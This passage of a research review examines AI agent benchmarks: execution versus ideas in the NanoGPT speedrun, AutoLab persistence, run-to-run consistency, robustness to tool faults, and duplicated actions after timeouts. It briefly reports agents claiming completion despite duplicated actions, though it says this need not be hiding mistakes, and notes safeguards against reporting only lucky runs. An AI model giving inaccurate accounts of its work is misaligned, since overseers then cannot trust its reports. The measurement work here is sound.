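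OpenAI's o3-mini recovered at least 40% from pseudocode hints but at most 26% from either kind of prose hint, although all three described the same change. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in turning a correct description into a program design. The other models don't show such a clear pattern.

A correct idea could even make the result worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it attempted the complex changes and wrote buggy code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs crashed less often than other models' programs, yet it recovered little. The researchers think it wrote sturdier code that did not correctly implement the faster method, which sounds like implementation drift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, wrote some much faster programs, but its crashed attempts eventually outnumbered its working ones. Search procedures with a dedicated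 debugging step did no better than those without one.

More information didn't reliably help either. One record depends on FlexAttention, a software module that was probably too new for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to know from training. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the module with examples, the share that o3-mini recovered on that record fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 9% to 7%.

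In a further test, o3-mini had to build each improvement on the script it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speed-up. The model had every hint throughout, so the drop probably comes from weaknesses in its own earlier code that cascaded from one task to the next.

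The benchmark comes close to isolating execution, but a short hint can leave out details that an implementer needs. The models may also have seen some of the records in training, which would make the tasks easier than they look. These models date from early 2025, and newer agents have attempted harder versions of the problem. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. They had no internet access, so missing ideas may explain that figure as much as poor execution does.

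*MLRC-Bench* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different set of machine learning problems. It gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from leading papers and from the reports of top competition entrants, but the ideas did not consistently improve the agent's results. This would be expected if the agent couldn't implement them, though it could also happen if some of the ideas suited the problems poorly.

### Similar ideas in different hands

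The speedrun has another track that counts training steps instead of minutes, and Prime Intellect used it for its 153 runs with 18 models. Agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but received no hints about it. The claimed human record of 2,600 steps was still awaiting acceptance. A new record required eight training runs with seeds that the agent could not change, and a script logged the source code with all eight losses, so the agent couldn't report only the lucky runs.

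Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of each model, including these:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Length of the run in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (better harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 |
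| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

According to Prime Intellect, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the models differed mainly in how they ran their experiments and read the results. Grok 4.5's two scaling bugs in row normalization are the clearest example of good ideas lost through faulty execution. Weaker models also abandoned whole families of methods after trying one seed, treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, and discarded small gains that couldn't set a record on their own.

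Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also revisited old results. Opus 5 set a record by retuning β2, an optimizer setting, after other parts of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization had made them useless. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each hurt alone but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. A negative result in this setting applies to one version of the program, so the idea may deserve another test when the program changes.

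In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the rulebook's estimate, which was slightly too large. Those runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent discovered that repeating the same program with the same seed also changes the loss a little, because GPUs don't always produce identical results. This variation is much smaller than seed noise, so comparing two programs on one shared seed can reveal a difference that two different seeds would hide. If the variation were a fifth as large as seed noise, and the seed shifted both programs equally, a single shared-seed comparison would detect the gain in the earlier calculation 96% of the time instead of 64%. The 30% bug rate would still reduce that to 67%.

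This is good evidence that skill in experimenting matters, but the experiment did not hold ideas fixed. It did not, for example, give row normalization to all 18 models and compare the results. Each agent chose which ideas to try, in what order and in which combinations, and Prime Intellect says the best runs combined research judgment with careful handling of noise. The company supports its account with episodes from the runs rather than a count of how many sound ideas each model lost. It has published the records of the runs, so outsiders can check whether those episodes are typical or unusually vivid.

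The ranking also has limits. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising one, so the table shows the best of a few attempts, after very different amounts of time. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps after 24 hours, less than the 54 or so that can separate two runs of the same model. Its 150-step lead over Grok 4.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. Prime Intellect also adjusted its launching and monitoring software during the study, and one of the harnesses it compared was its own.

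### When people carry out the ideas

Having capable people carry out an agent's ideas removes most of the agent's execution problems. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea for a new way of prompting language models, written either by a human expert or by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their idea and wrote a short paper, and reviewers then scored the papers and code. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew who had written the ideas. Other reviewers had scored the written ideas in an earlier study, so each idea's scores could be compared before and after execution.

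| Score from 1 to 10 | 19 human ideas, before and after | 24 LLM ideas, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the LLM ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. They also ended up lower, but that difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of one paper aren't independent evidence.

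Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger fall. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal ratings for faithfulness to the original idea (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and equal ratings for code quality. In both groups, the researchers changed about three details per project, such as the data set or the language model tested, but kept the core methods. They spent less time on the LLM ideas (94 hours against 113), although they reported knowing those topics slightly better.

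Some changes did weaken the LLM ideas. One proposal, *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting*, had impressed a reviewer with its plan to have native speakers judge the output. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the LLM ideas went through a similar change, and none of the human ideas did. Excluding those six didn't change the result.

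More often, the written idea had looked good because reviewers assumed it would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the measurements, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor experimental design. One method was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly related. Among the LLM ideas, those that had seemed more exciting even tended to be less exciting than the others once tried.

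So an agent's bad result can come from an idea that would have given disappointing results even if a competent human had carried it out. It is less clear how often this happens with current agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and clever prompts take few resources to test and are easy to make sound good. The ideas were also written in a single round, whereas an agent in a long run can revise its ideas after each experiment.

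Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, provide a smaller piece of evidence that a judge who sees only the text often favors an untested idea. They paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and being able to search the literature did not prevent such choices. Some of the untested versions may really have been better.

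Better ideas can also raise scores when the same model writes the code. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) splits the work on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, between one model that suggests ideas and another that writes the code. Training the first model, the small Qwen3-8B, raised the average score on 51 tasks from 53.2 to 58.4.

An adviser may help partly by getting the coder to keep working, and not only by supplying ideas. On 22 easier tasks, the researchers replaced the adviser with one of two fixed replies, neither of which contained an idea about the task. The coder averaged 68.7 when the reply was that the adviser had no suggestions, and 75.0 when the reply told it to keep improving its solution. The difference suggests that being told to continue accounts for some of the benefit of advice, although the sample is small and the tasks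 differ from the other 51.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025) reports that narrowing the range of ideas that agents considered on MLE-bench lowered their scores. Execution could partly explain this effect. An agent that tries five versions of one method may hit the same obstacle every time, whereas with five different methods it can fail to implement two and still have three left.

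### Persistence and the parts of a run

Another approach lets agents choose their own ideas but measures what they do along the way. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 36 tasks, each starting with a correct but deliberately mediocre program that the agent has two to twelve hours to improve. The tasks include speeding up sorting code, writing GPU programs and training small models. Most performance tasks give a score of 0.5 for matching a hidden expert solution and up to 1 for beating it.

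Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, the best result among 17 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50. One task was to speed up code for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate parts of a text. The starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. In its best run, Opus 4.6 revised and timed the code 44 times in about 40 minutes and reached 18 milliseconds. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and stopped early. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster version than the one it submitted but mistakenly rejected it as a rule violation.

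Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in testing and revising predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt does. This is largely a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since agents may continue because they still have promising ideas and stop when they run out. Agents can also score well with less persistence. Gemini 3.1 Pro took second place with a median of 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6.

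A comparison of two harnesses by Xu and colleagues, run on 25 of the tasks, comes closer to testing the effect of persistence. One was the standard harness, and the other had a prompt that told agents to keep optimizing and not to submit the first version that passed. With the second harness, MiMo-V2.5 gained 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.13, while GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. The prompt contained no task-specific ideas, so the two models that gained had probably been stopping too soon or testing too little. But the harnesses differed in more than the prompt, and those other differences may have contributed.

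Working for longer isn't enough if the agent never submits anything. Xu and colleagues examined all 302 zero-scoring runs by the 11 main models and found that several models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, often ran out of time without making a final submission. In nine of its twelve runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. Those zeros are weak evidence about its ideas, because it had barely begun to test them.

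Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, used the same 36 tasks to find out where runs lose ground. They gave seven models the same harness, ran each model three times per task, and calculated three scores from the recorded test results:

- Solution Framing measures how high the agent's best result climbs and how early.
- Execution measures how reliably the agent's successive versions run and pass any correctness check, with a deduction for build errors along the way.
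- Feedback Control measures whether the agent keeps its best version and recovers when a change makes things worse.

| Model | Final score | Solution Framing | Execution | Feedback Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

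GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro perform almost equally well overall but have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 produces working code more reliably, while Gemini does better on Feedback Control. Gemini's advantage there is doubtful, though, because it submitted only about 2.5 versions per run for evaluation, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5, so it had few chances to make its result worse. When its result did get worse, Gemini recovered less well than GPT-5.5.

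All seven models have high Execution scores, between 0.880 and 0.967, while their Solution Framing scores range from 0.473 to 0.612. "Execution" here covers only whether the code runs and passes its checks, which is much narrower than its meaning in the rest of this report, so the gap doesn't show that agents execute well and mainly lack good ideas. Grok 4.5's faulty row normalization might have scored well on Execution, because a training program with a scaling bug still runs. The disappointing loss would instead have lowered Solution Framing, which depends on measured results and therefore on the quality of both the code and the idea. Dropping a good idea after one unlucky seed would also lower Solution Framing.

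The results by type of task fit this reading. On the model development tasks, the closest to Prime Intellect's experiment, Execution was at its highest (0.985) and Feedback Control at its lowest (0.743). Agents had little trouble producing programs that ran but more trouble keeping their progress. GPU programming had the lowest scores for both Solution Framing (0.370) and Execution (0.850), so agents there struggled both to find fast solutions and to make them work.

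Scoring smaller stages of the work could help distinguish a flawed idea from flawed execution. *ARE-bench* (2026) sorts 1,173 checklist items for 75 research tasks into seven stages, with separate scores for design, code, execution and analysis. A flawed experimental plan would then lower a different score than a flawed program would, if the grader can tell the two apart.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that held the program fixed and changed what the agent knew about it. Around the middle of a run, they gave a copy of the current program to a fresh instance of the same model, without the conversation, notes or code comments from the first half. They then compared the next version each agent produced. On average over 32 tasks, six of the seven models did better with their experience intact, by between 0.036 for Opus 4.7 and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Remembering failed attempts and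 working settings therefore helped beyond the improvements already in the code. In some runs it did harm, because the agent held on to a premature conclusion or kept refining a poor approach.

The repeated runs suggest that weaker models often fall short of what they can do. The gap between the best and worst of the seven models was 0.237 in average score, but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues took the best of three runs on each task. A model that reaches a good solution in one run but not in the next two had a workable idea at least once. Its lower average may come from not thinking of that idea again or from failing to make it work, and the final scores don't show which.

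## Experiments that repeat a task or disturb its tools and environment

An agent can fail a task that it solved the day before with the same model, instructions and tools. Experimenters therefore need to know how often the agent fails under unchanged conditions before they blame a failure on a renamed tool or a dropped connection.

### The same task, run again

Toolathlon, a public benchmark, contains many repeated runs of the same tasks. Its tasks take about 20 turns of tool calls on average and involve programs such as Gmail, the database service BigQuery and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed the records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Among 2,286 pairs of one model and one task:

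- 12.5% succeeded in all three runs
- 65.0% failed in all three
- 22.5% had mixed results

In the terms used earlier, pass@3 was 35% and pass^3 was 12.5%. The counts also imply that when a model solved a task in one run, it failed 32% of its other runs at that task. A single run succeeded about 24% of the time. If every model-task pair had that same chance, 54% of pairs would have had mixed results, but only 22.5% did. Many pairs are therefore close to certain success or certain failure, and retrying would do little for them.

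Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether longer tasks make agents less reliable. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, which take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. Scores include partial credit. For example, in a task about database code that sends too many queries, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

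The fall in software engineering is large, but it doesn't show that results became less consistent. An agent that earns exactly half the credit on a long task every time is perfectly consistent. Khanal and colleagues also report a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success rates on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. It compares tasks with each other, not runs of one task. Suppose a strong model always solves 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and never solves the rest. Its factor is

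(0.50 × 0.50) / (0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 5.3,

even though no result ever changes between runs. A weaker model that always solves 60% of short tasks and 20% of long ones gets 0.67. Khanal and colleagues found factors of at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group, which could simply mean that the strongest models rarely fail short tasks.

Their detector for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, has a similar problem. It flags a sudden rise in the variety of tools used in the last five calls. It would miss an agent stuck on one command, and might flag one that starts searching, reading and testing to track down a bug. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to ambitious strategies, but some of those runs may have been ordinary debugging.

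### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

Lee offers an explanation for the mixed results. Successful runs of a task tend to use the same tools, and an agent that happens to wander away from them is more likely to fail. To measure this, Lee takes the set C of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on a task, and compares it with the set T of tools used in a particular run:

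adherence = (tools in both T and C) / (tools in either T or C).

If the usual set has four tools, and a run uses three of them plus one other, its adherence is 3/5 = 0.6. When scoring a run, Lee leaves out all runs by models from the same family, so that a model isn't compared with a path based on its own behavior.

Within the mixed pairs, adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. In Lee's regression, a difference of that size goes with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. In roughly 40% of the mixed pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the usual path than the failed ones.

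The argument for a causal link compares only runs of the same model on the same task. Skill and difficulty therefore can't explain why some runs succeed and others fail, which leaves the randomness in how the model picks its words. Lee argues that this randomness can't depend on whether a run will later succeed, so the departures from the path must cause the failures.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the randomness that changes an agent's choice of tools also changes everything else it writes. In one run, an agent might type the wrong customer number, get a confusing reply, try several unusual tools to make sense of it, and fail. The wrong number would have caused both the detour and the failure. Lee concedes that some unobserved difference between runs could have this effect, and proposes to settle the question by copying a run at the three-quarter mark, leaving one copy alone and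 pushing the other back towards the usual tools.

The timing of the gap doesn't settle the question either. Successful and failed runs had nearly the same adherence through the first half, and differed by only 0.015 at the three-quarter mark. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift rather than one early mistake. But the measure records only tool names. If an agent used the right tool to read the wrong file at step two, the measure wouldn't show the mistake until the agent began to struggle. If trouble makes agents use unusual tools, the gap should also appear late.

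Lee's evidence that departures lead to more departures is somewhat stronger. After a call to an unusual tool, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. This calculation compares calls within the same run, so a mixture of easy and hard runs can't explain the increase, though it could explain the error rates that Rahman and colleagues reported. However, one detour often needs several calls to the same tool, which may account for some of the increase. The effect was also nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7).

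Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of the mixed runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. If they did only as well as the average run in the mixed pairs, the overall success rate would be about 49%. A real monitor also couldn't identify in advance which tasks were mixed, so it would waste restarts on tasks the model never solves.

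### Scores for consistency and robustness

Some experiments keep the task but alter something around it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with repeated runs of the same task. The study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

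Each agent attempted every task five times. The measure of outcome consistency is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. Other consistency measures compare the actions taken, their order, and the time and money spent.

To measure robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

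- **Tool faults.** With a probability of 20%, they injected a failure such as a timeout, an authentication error or a malformed reply.
- **Environment changes.** They altered the form of the tools but kept the meaning, for example by reordering fields, renaming parameters or writing dates differently.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction.

In each case, the robustness score is

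R = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio compares averages, so an agent that loses ten tasks after a change and gains ten others still scores a perfect 1.

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to tool faults and environment changes. Rewording the task still lowered many models' scores, by widely varying amounts. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

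Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, while the study's overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. That score is the average of consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. Self-prediction did improve in one respect, as newer models' stated confidence matches their results more closely.

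Some of the lag arises because the consistency measure scores reliable failure as highly as reliable success. If a model's chance of success on every task rose from 10% to 90%, (2p − 1)² would be 0.64 both before and after, yet pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row, would rise from 0.001% to 59%. With only five runs, a model with a 50% chance of success also scores 0.2 on average, not 0. An engineer who wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent edits two files in the same order every time, although an auditor might. For somebody who needs a task done every time, pass^5 would be a better guide than the overall score.

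### Which disturbances hurt most

Three newer benchmarks test a wider range of disturbances. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters four kinds of information an agent receives: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of tools. It alters each kind in three ways, by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false. It applies the twelve resulting combinations to 25 Toolathlon tasks and to 25 banking, consulting and law tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark.

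*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated noise in the user's messages from noise in the tools' replies. It tested 24 models on customer service, everyday services such as food delivery, and search. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 199 short tasks, each requiring a tool call in a single turn. It tested 21 models, mostly small ones with up to 32 billion parameters, under 22 types of disturbance.

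| Study | Average drop | Most damaging disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues (AgentPerturb), office work | 21.8% of the undisturbed score | False procedures, narrowly |
| Xu and colleagues (AgentPerturb), Toolathlon | 26.4% of the undisturbed score | Details missing from the user's request |
| Wang and colleagues (AgentNoiseBench) | 20.8% of the undisturbed score | Tool calls that fail outright |
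| Zhou and colleagues (AgentRobustBench) | Under 5 to about 40 percentage points, by category | Misleading tool names and descriptions |

In AgentRobustBench, typing errors and paraphrases lowered scores by less than 5 points. Duplicate or redundant tools usually lowered them by 10 to 20 points, and an error on the first tool call by about 30. The largest drop, about 40 points, came from giving one of two similar tools a misleading name or description. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested speed or a low price, even though its description listed a higher cost. Larger models did not reliably do better. For example, failed calls lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29.3.

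AgentNoiseBench also found that noisy tools hurt agents more than noisy users did. On its main customer-service benchmark, the average score across its published results fell from 0.64 to 0.42 with noisy tools, but only to 0.56 with noisy users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to guess what an unclear request means, but can't guess what a database contains when a query fails. Noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise near the start or end.

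These results seem to contradict Rabanser and colleagues, who found that agents coped well with tool faults and less well with paraphrases. Differences between the tests could explain this. Rabanser and colleagues included much stronger models, injected occasional faults and let agents carry on afterwards. AgentRobustBench made every first call fail and scored only the next turn. A claim that an agent is "robust to tool failures" therefore means little without knowing how often tools failed and how many chances the agent had to recover.

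The AgentPerturb results are the most relevant to current agents because the ten models tested include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on office work and 12.6% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 46.6% on office work, while the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only 4.4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was not statistically significant.

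However, each model attempted each version of a task only once, so ordinary variation between runs is mixed in with the effect of the disturbances. Lee's counts give a rough idea of how much. If the chance of success is p, three runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p). With 22.5% of pairs mixed, p(1 − p) averages 0.075, and a score from one run of each of 25 tasks has a standard deviation of

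√(0.075/25) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Toolathlon dropped by 4.3 points, which is small enough that it could be luck. The average drop across ten models was 6.6 points, which is much harder to attribute to luck because averaging over ten models reduces the noise to about 1.8 points. This calculation assumes that these newer models vary as much between runs as the ones Lee studied.

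The most damaging disturbance on Toolathlon was a request that lacked a necessary detail. The agent could succeed only by asking for the detail, which a simulated user then supplied, so the result reflects whether an agent asks questions as much as whether it can cope with noise. The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment could not have recovered that way because they had orders never to ask for input.

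### Faults that give no warning

In a smaller analysis of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the size of a change to the tools was a poor predictor of its effect. Removing a tool lowered the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3, and making a tool's description false lowered it by 21.1. In one example, the false description claimed that a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. There were about 20 cases of each change, so these figures are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense. A missing tool is easy to notice, and a call to a fake one presumably fails, but a false description of a working tool triggers no error that would lead the agent to doubt the description.

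Xu and colleagues then read 30 records in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had solved the original task but failed the disturbed one. In 27, the agent never said that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, it accepted a false value and used it in later work. The agent did not suspect in any of the 30 records that somebody had altered its instructions, notes or tools.

Agents seem to trust their inputs without checking them, but this sample can't show how often. It covers one model, which the researchers chose because it had the largest drop, and it leaves out runs where the agent noticed a problem and recovered. Twenty of the 30 failures were on Toolathlon, where, even without any disturbance, Lee's models failed about a third of their other attempts at tasks they had solved before. So some of these agents may have failed for reasons unrelated to the altered input.

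### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang et al., 2026) logged what tools returned while agents worked through nine public benchmarks. The log was meant to collect realistic errors for training, but it also roughly shows how common they are. Of 177,700 replies, 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. If errors struck independently at that rate, a run of 20 tool calls would have a 5% chance of avoiding them. Errors probably cluster, since a service that goes down stays down for a while, so more than 5% of such runs will avoid them. Even so, agents need to handle tool errors to get through long tasks.

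| Type of error | Share of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% |
| Timeout | 14.7% |
| Resource not found | 10.5% |
| Invalid arguments | 10.2% |
| General execution failure | 8.3% |
| Too many requests | 4.5% |
| Network connection | 0.3% |

The 14% includes errors that the agent causes itself by asking for a file that doesn't exist or sending a badly formed date. Those two categories account for about a fifth of the total. The log also comes from benchmarks, mostly of office, legal and other professional work, rather than live use. A software project has its own mix of errors, and failed tests and compiler errors are a normal part of the work.

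With those reservations, the 20% fault rate that Rabanser and colleagues chose looks realistic, while a test in which the first call always fails is a deliberate stress test. Zhou and colleagues tied each of their 22 disturbances to a real bug report or a published study, so such faults do happen, but a bug report doesn't show how often. Wang and colleagues started from logs of real interactions but then tuned their noise generator to do as much damage as possible to a strong model, OpenAI's o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. Their 20.8% therefore probably overstates the loss under ordinary conditions.

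The scoring can be unrealistic too. After a failed first call, AgentRobustBench gives full credit to an agent that tries again with the right tool and none to an agent that gives up. Retrying is reasonable when a server is briefly overloaded, but Dong and colleagues point out that after an authentication error, the agent needs new credentials or somebody's permission. Under this scoring, an agent that stopped to ask for them would get no credit.

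A more basic limitation is that the log contains only errors that a tool reported. If a search returned last month's data or a tool's description was outdated, the log would show a normal reply. It therefore can't show how common these unreported faults are, although the Hunyuan results suggest that they do the most damage.

### A command that takes effect twice

Retrying after a timeout can also do harm. Suppose an agent asks a deployment service to deploy version 2.4 of a program to a test server. The service starts the deployment, but its reply is lost and the agent's request times out. The agent sends the request again, changing the description from "Deploy 2.4" to "Deploy version 2.4 (second try)". The service treats this as a new request and deploys the program twice. Repeating a deployment to a test server may only waste time, but repeating a customer's payment or a database change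 can do real damage.

In this example the new wording makes no difference, because the service would also have carried out an identical request twice. Wording matters when a service accepts an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request so that the service carries it out no more than once. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, the service returns the original result. Payment services such as Stripe reject a request that reuses a key with different contents. If the agent rewrites the request and attaches a new key, the service treats it as a second order.

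In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied such cases in LIMBO, a simulation with six services (social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and deployments) and a ledger that records everything that really happened. The experiment covered 25,930 runs by nine recent models. Most instructions ended with a sentence asking the agent to do everything exactly once.

How often agents duplicated an action depended mainly on whether they could find out what had happened:

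- **The action took effect, but the reply was lost.** The agent can check the list of deployments, find the first one and stop. The strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, and weaker models in 18%.
- **The request was still on its way.** The agent checks the list, finds nothing and sends the request again. Then the original arrives as well. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.
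- **The network delivered one request twice.** The agent sees an ordinary success message. The strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs.

Li proves that better reasoning can't fully solve the case of a delayed request. The proof compares a world in which the request has vanished with one in which it will arrive later. Until the request arrives, every check gives the same answer in both worlds. An agent that always finishes the job in the first world must resend the request at some point. If the original arrives after that point in the second world, the agent will already have resent it, and the action will happen twice.

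Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In one of Li's conditions, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with each doubling of the delay equally likely. An agent that waited a full hour before checking would still miss a share of

ln(120/60) / ln(120/0.667) ≈ 13%

of the late requests (the times are in minutes).

Changing the service works much better. When every action that changed something accepted a key, agents attached one 98% of the time without any other prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. Results differed little among the three commercial harnesses that Li tested. But when the software between the agent and the service silently retried failed requests, the share of runs that did everything exactly once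 fell from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. These failures are silent because nothing in the last step shows that anything went wrong. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent has no warning and an honest agent would report success, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents hide their mistakes.

The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, because it triggered a fault in nearly every run. In the log that Dong and colleagues collected, timeouts made up about 2% of all replies. Many of the calls that timed out only read data, so an agent could safely repeat them, and the log doesn't record whether the others had taken effect.

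### Changed dependencies, missing packages and broken builds

Most of these experiments use office or customer-service tools. None updates a software library, removes a package, breaks a build or changes a repository while an agent is working. There is therefore little evidence on how such changes affect engineering agents, even though they are among the most common problems in software projects.

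A few results come close. Li's simulation includes deployments and records of database migrations. Li also cites a 2026 study by Sun that tested five models in 81 software-engineering scenarios. After a timeout, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to check the status. AgentRobustBench includes an error message that a parameter is no longer valid, as might happen after a library update, but only in tasks that need a single tool call. In the speedrun benchmark described earlier, two models struggled with a software module that was probably too new to be in their training data. The module's version was never varied, so they may have struggled for another reason.

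A proper test might find that agents handle obvious faults better than quiet ones. If a package is missing, Python stops with an error that names it, and a capable agent will usually install it. But when an updated library changes a default setting, the training program may run to the end and produce a slightly worse loss, which the agent could easily blame on its idea. This is a guess from experiments with other kinds of tools, and engineering agents have the advantage of being able to read the library's source code and run tests.

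Engineering faults also differ because repairing them can change the experiment, as swapping the optimizer did in the earlier training example. The test would therefore have to check both that the final program ran and that it still used the intended method.

Such an experiment would repeat a set of repository tasks in both a normal environment and a disturbed one. If results varied between runs as much as in Lee's data, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points would take about 120 runs in each environment, for example 24 tasks with five runs each. That is practical for bug fixes that take minutes, but much less so for training runs that take a day.

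## What annotated records of failed runs show

Most failed runs have no known cause, unlike those in which an experimenter deliberately changed something, such as a tool's name. Researchers therefore look for the cause afterwards by annotating the records. A person or a language model reads a run step by step, marks the wrong steps and sorts the mistakes by type. The failures are real rather than arranged, but the annotator has to infer their causes without being able to change anything in the run.

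### Choosing the step to blame

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a Gemini model had to create a folder at /srv/shared and set rules for who could use it. The agent's first command used sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and failed with the error "sudo: not found". An annotator could mark this as the first mistake, because the agent hadn't checked whether it needed sudo. But the command did no damage, and removing the word "sudo" would have fixed it.

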